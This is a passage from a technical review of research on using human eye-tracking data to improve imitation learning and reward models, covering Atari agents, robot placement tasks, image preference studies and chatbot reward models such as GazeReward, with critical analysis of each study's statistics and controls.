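| Game | 30 minutes of play, no gaze | 30 minutes, gaze | 300 minutes, no gaze | 300 minutes, gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,023 | 66,445 | 15,232 | 17,073 |
| Breakout | 46 | 387 | 53 | 438 |
| Centipede | 8,369 | 20,762 | 16,363 | 13,533 |
| Demon Attack | 3,846 | 6,767 | 463 | 17,589 |
| Frostbite | 1 | 37 | 23 | 208 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 967 | 577 | 314 | 527 |
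| Phoenix | 304 | 503 | 4,322 | 2,124 |
| Seaquest | 0 | 759 | 0 | 729 |
| Space Invaders | 607 | 924 | 411 | 1,564 |

With 30 minutes of play per game, gaze raised the score in 15 games and lowered it only in Ms. Pac-Man. In the other four, the agents with and without gaze both scored zero. The published average gain of 390 per cent depends heavily on Frostbite, where gaze raised the score from 1 to 37. Both scores are very low compared with the 1,628 that ordinary cloning achieved. The median gain was about 71 per cent, or 36 per cent with 300 minutes of play.

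Some of these scores fell with ten times as much data, which should have helped. The Demon Attack agent without gaze dropped from 3,846 to 463, and the Asterix agent with gaze lost three quarters of its score. Each score is an average over 30 episodes, which doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out. Trying nine strengths of the gaze loss may also have inflated the gains.

Breakout is the most convincing case, since gaze multiplied the score by about eight with either amount of data. The earlier examples of the blurring test, a success in Breakout and a failure in Ms. Pac-Man, came from these reward networks. Both results fit the idea that gaze helps when it changes what the reward depends on. But no T-REX agent was trained on a map of moving objects, and with a form of cloning, such a map had worked about as well as gaze in most games.

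### A ladle between a bowl and a plate

Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, studied a case where the demonstrator's actions can't reveal the goal. Twenty people, half of them experienced with robot arms, taught a robot while wearing eye-tracking glasses. They either guided its arm by hand or did the task themselves in front of its camera. Tracking problems left usable data from 16 participants for each task.

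In one task, people poured pasta from cups into bowls, either with their own hands or by guiding a robot arm. They looked mostly at the objects they needed. When they used their own hands, their gaze matched the target of the current action at least 70 per cent of the time. When they guided the arm, they kept glancing at the gripper and shifted their gaze between objects 12 times as many times, partly because guiding took minutes instead of seconds. Adding gaze to networks that recognized the current step from video raised accuracy by 6 percentage points in one of four comparisons and by about 1 point in the others.

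In the other task, people had to place a ladle either to the right of a bowl or to the left of a plate. The bowl and plate stood side by side, so both instructions led to the same spot between them. A robot that saw only the placement couldn't tell which object the ladle should go next to if someone later moved the bowl and plate. People looked longer at the object named in the instruction, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for experts guiding the arm.

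Saran and colleagues added this information to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates how probable different reward functions are, given a demonstration. A reward function here assigns weights to positions around each object. Let *wᵢ* be the total weight around object *i* and *fᵢ* the time the teacher spent looking at it. Gaze adds the penalty

$$\sum_{i,j} I_{ij}\,\frac{f_i}{f_j}$$

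where *Iᵢⱼ* is 1 if the teacher looked longer at *i* than at *j* but the reward function gives *i* less weight, and 0 otherwise. The paper prints the negative of this sum as a probability, which it can't be, but it makes sense as a penalty on the logarithm of one.

If the teacher looks at the bowl for three seconds and the plate for one, a reward function based on the plate gets a penalty of 3, while one based on the bowl gets none. If the times are 1.1 seconds and one second, the plate-based function still gets a penalty of 1.1, so a trivial difference in looking time counts for more than it should.

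The researchers tested the learned rewards on 100 simulated arrangements of the bowl and plate. The loss in the table is how much lower the robot's chosen position scores than the best position under the true instruction.

| Demonstrations | Bowl, no gaze | Bowl, gaze | Plate, no gaze | Plate, gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with guided arm | 0.619 | 0.329 | 0.081 | 0.032 |
| 5 with own hands | 0.678 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
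| 1 with guided arm | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.666 | 0.225 |
| 1 with own hands | 0.486 | 0.098 | 0.184 | 0.120 |

Without gaze, the robot has to choose one object, so it does well on one instruction and badly on the other, and the two losses add up to about 0.7 in every row. Gaze reduced the loss in all eight comparisons. With five demonstrations by hand, it cut the average loss over the two instructions from 0.36 to 0.03. When people instead guided the arm and kept looking at the gripper, it cut the average from 0.35 to 0.18.

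This is good evidence that gaze can show which object a goal refers to, but the researchers chose a placement that made gaze as useful as possible. A second demonstration with the bowl and plate further apart would also have shown which object was meant, without an eye tracker.

Looking time still doesn't show whether an object is good or bad. Suppose a teacher watches a hot pan to keep the ladle from touching it. The robot should take the pan into account by staying away from it, but the formula as written would favour reward functions that give more weight to positions around the pan.

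### Looking time and liking

In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) found that people looked slightly longer at the images they preferred. They recorded the gaze of 30 people, who each chose between the images in 60 AI-generated pairs. On average, participants looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and the other for 2.13. The difference was consistent across people, but the chosen image got only 52 per cent of the time they spent looking at the two.

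Gaze indicated people's choices most clearly just before they made them. People divided their gaze about evenly between the images until roughly a second before they pressed the key, when their gaze began to shift towards the one they were about to choose. By the moment of choice, they were looking at it about 80 per cent of the time. The last fixation alone predicted the choice with 76 per cent accuracy, and a model that also used 22 other gaze measures did no better. Without the last fixation, that model's accuracy was 68 per cent. The first fixation did not predict the choice.

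Much of this signal may reflect a decision the person has already made, which adds little when she is about to record her choice anyway. Gaze can also help form the preference, as it did in earlier research that Papadopoulos and colleagues cite. Their own participants looked wherever they wanted, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. If looking shifts choices, a page layout that draws the eyes to one option would bias both the gaze data and the preference labels, and the two would seem to confirm each other.

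The relationship might also weaken or reverse when one image has an obvious flaw. A hand with six fingers attracts attention but doesn't make people prefer the image. The researchers removed some images with severe flaws and didn't examine which parts of the images people looked at.

Gaze was more useful for judging how sure people were. They looked back and forth between the images more often when they reported low confidence (0.38 switches a second) than when they reported high confidence (0.31). The number of switches separated high-confidence choices from the rest with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 per cent for response time and 55 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Developers could give less weight to hesitant choices when training a reward model, although asking people how sure they are is simpler.

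With text, the link between longer looking and preference can reverse. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tracked the gaze of 24 people reading pairs of chatbot responses to 360 prompts. People spent longer per word on the rejected responses, but the effect was small. If the differences follow a bell curve, the rejected response got more time per word in about 58 per cent of pairs.

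The preferred responses contained far more words, so people may still have spent longer on them in total. A reward model could therefore learn opposite links between reading time and preference, depending on whether it used total time or time per word. The preference labels also came from the original data set, not from the people whose eyes the researchers tracked, and some of those people may have preferred the response labeled as rejected.

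Eye movements alone don't show why a reader lingered on a word or reread a passage. She may spend extra time on a word because it is long, the sentence is clumsy or the claim is surprising. She may reread a passage because she enjoyed it or because her mind wandered the first time.

### GazeReward

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura et al., 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) added predicted reading behaviour to reward models for chatbots. Its method, GazeReward, uses one of two existing models to estimate how people would read each word. One predicts total reading time, and the other predicts five measures, including the number of fixations on a word and the duration of the first. A small network converts the estimates into the format the reward model uses for text. GazeReward then either places them before the text or adds them to the representation of each word.

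The researchers trained reward models on two human preference datasets, OASST1 and HelpSteer2, with roughly 6,000 pairs each, and tested them on 416 and 364 other pairs, respectively. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the model scored the preferred response higher, averaged over three training runs. The last column covers every version of the method the researchers tried.

| Preference data | Base model | Without gaze | With predicted gaze |
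|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 68.3–71.5% |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 68.9–70.2% |
| OASST1 | Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 67.6–71.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 57.9–62.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7% | 58.5–62.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 56.0–58.7% |

All 30 versions beat the model without gaze. The paper's introduction reports gains of "over 10%", but these are relative, and the largest gain in the table is 9 percentage points. With 364 test pairs, the choice of pairs alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 2.6 points, so chance could explain much of the ranking of the versions. Chance is less likely to explain the improvement across all 30.

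The reward models without gaze were weak, however. On HelpSteer2 they did little better than guessing. On RewardBench, a separate test where guessing would score 50 per cent, the three models trained on OASST1 scored between 41 and 51 per cent without gaze, and the best versions with predicted gaze scored between 58 and 61 per cent. Almost any change that improved training might have helped models this weak.

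The ablations compared base models, gaze predictors, sets of reading measures and ways of adding those measures. Placing the predicted measures before the text gave more consistent results, but adding them to each word gave the highest scores on HelpSteer2. Using five measures instead of two from the same predictor helped in six of ten comparisons, so the extra measures may not matter.

### What predicted gaze can add

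GazeReward computes its reading measures from text instead of recording people's gaze as they read the responses. The reward model already has that text, which limits what the measures can contribute.

Let *x* be the prompt and response, *g*(*x*) the predicted reading measures and *y* whether people prefer the response. The gaze predictor doesn't change during training, so a given text always produces the same measures, whoever reads it. Anyone who has the text can therefore calculate them. Finding out *g*(*x*) after *x* can't change what we should believe about the preference:

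$$P(y \mid x,\, g(x)) = P(y \mid x)$$

The best possible reward model with text and predicted gaze is therefore exactly as accurate as the best possible one with text alone. Recorded gaze could improve accuracy because it can differ between readers of the same text, while predicted gaze is the same for all of them. For example, one reader may find an answer condescending and give up halfway while another reads to the end.

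Real reward models are much worse than the best possible one, so predicted gaze can still help them. The gaze predictors learned from recordings of real readers and may have picked up how hard people find particular words, which a reward model might struggle to learn from 6,000 pairs. In that case gaze research has contributed useful knowledge, but about readers in general, and word length and word frequency might help as much.

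The gain could also come from the added networks or the order of the input. The small conversion network has about half a million trainable parameters, and one of the predictors is a language model with 125 million parameters. Because these base models process text from left to right, placing the gaze estimates first gives the reward model a preview of the whole response before it processes the first word. Repeating the text would also provide a preview, without any gaze data.

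Replacing the reading measures with random numbers would test for an effect of added capacity. Shuffling the real measures among the words would test whether it matters which word gets the longer time. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report neither control. The omission is serious because random regions worked as well as meaningful ones in the question-answering experiments described earlier.

The eye-tracking study of chatbot responses gives another reason for doubt. It applied one of GazeReward's two predictors to the responses people had read. Total reading time differed between preferred and rejected responses by 0.20 standard deviations with recorded gaze, but by only 0.12 with predicted gaze. For responses on which all readers agreed, no predicted measure differed significantly between preferred and rejected responses, though the length of the first fixation came close. Patterns across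 individual words might still carry more information than these averages.

The predicted gaze maps in the T-REX experiment can't add information to the game images either. But the predictor learned from people playing the same games, so it could pass on what players look at during the task. GazeReward's predictors learned from people who were reading, not comparing chatbot responses.

### Recorded gaze against the text alone

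Gaze tells us something more about a reader's preference only if it improves on predictions from the text. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using ordinary webcams, in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. Online workers questioned pairs of chatbots about topics they had chosen and said which response they preferred. The researchers recorded the workers' gaze and mouse movements about ten times a second and collected 695 comparisons.

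They then trained reward models to predict the workers' choices, and used the predictions to train eight small language models. Another AI model rated the language models' responses from 1 to 10 before and after this training. In the table, the reward models that use gaze or mouse data also use the lengths of the question and responses.

| What the reward model used | Accuracy | Gain in rating |
|---|---|---|
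| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, no mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, no gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64.2% | 0.19 |

Gaze seems to predict something that the text doesn't, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the text-only model is a language model, while the others are random forests, which combine many decision trees. There is no random forest that uses only the text lengths, so part of the gap may come from the type of model. Second, Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful measures from all 695 comparisons, including those they later used for testing, which makes the accuracies look too good. A random forest that used every measure reached 60.7 per cent accuracy.

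Once the model had mouse data, gaze added only 1.5 points. People move the mouse to scroll through long responses, so mouse data already shows roughly how far they have read. The model relied on gaze more when responses were short. Webcam gaze is also much noisier than gaze from a laboratory tracker.

How far a person read into a response was an informative measure. The further she read, the higher the model's predicted probability that she preferred that response. She may have read on because she liked it, or reading more may have made her like it.

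Adding gaze made the reward model slightly more accurate but reduced the gain in rating from 0.35 to 0.19, a difference of about two standard errors. The researchers suspect that the model fitted noise in the gaze data. The abstract reports the 64 per cent accuracy of the version with gaze, but the near-tripling of the text model's gain that it also reports comes from the version without gaze. Training on the workers' actual choices improved the rating by only 0.11, so predicting choices accurately evidently isn't enough for good training. The researchers attribute this to the predicted choices including a confidence level, which their training method can use and which the actual choices lack.

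The laboratory recordings of chatbot readers would allow a cleaner test. Up to three people read the same responses, and each also picked a favourite. Researchers could train one reward model on the text and each reader's own gaze, and another on the same text and a different reader's gaze. Swapping readers would keep the part of the gaze that depends on the text and remove the part specific to the person. If readers' own gaze predicted their choices better than another reader's gaze did, it would contain information about their preferences that no model could compute from the text.
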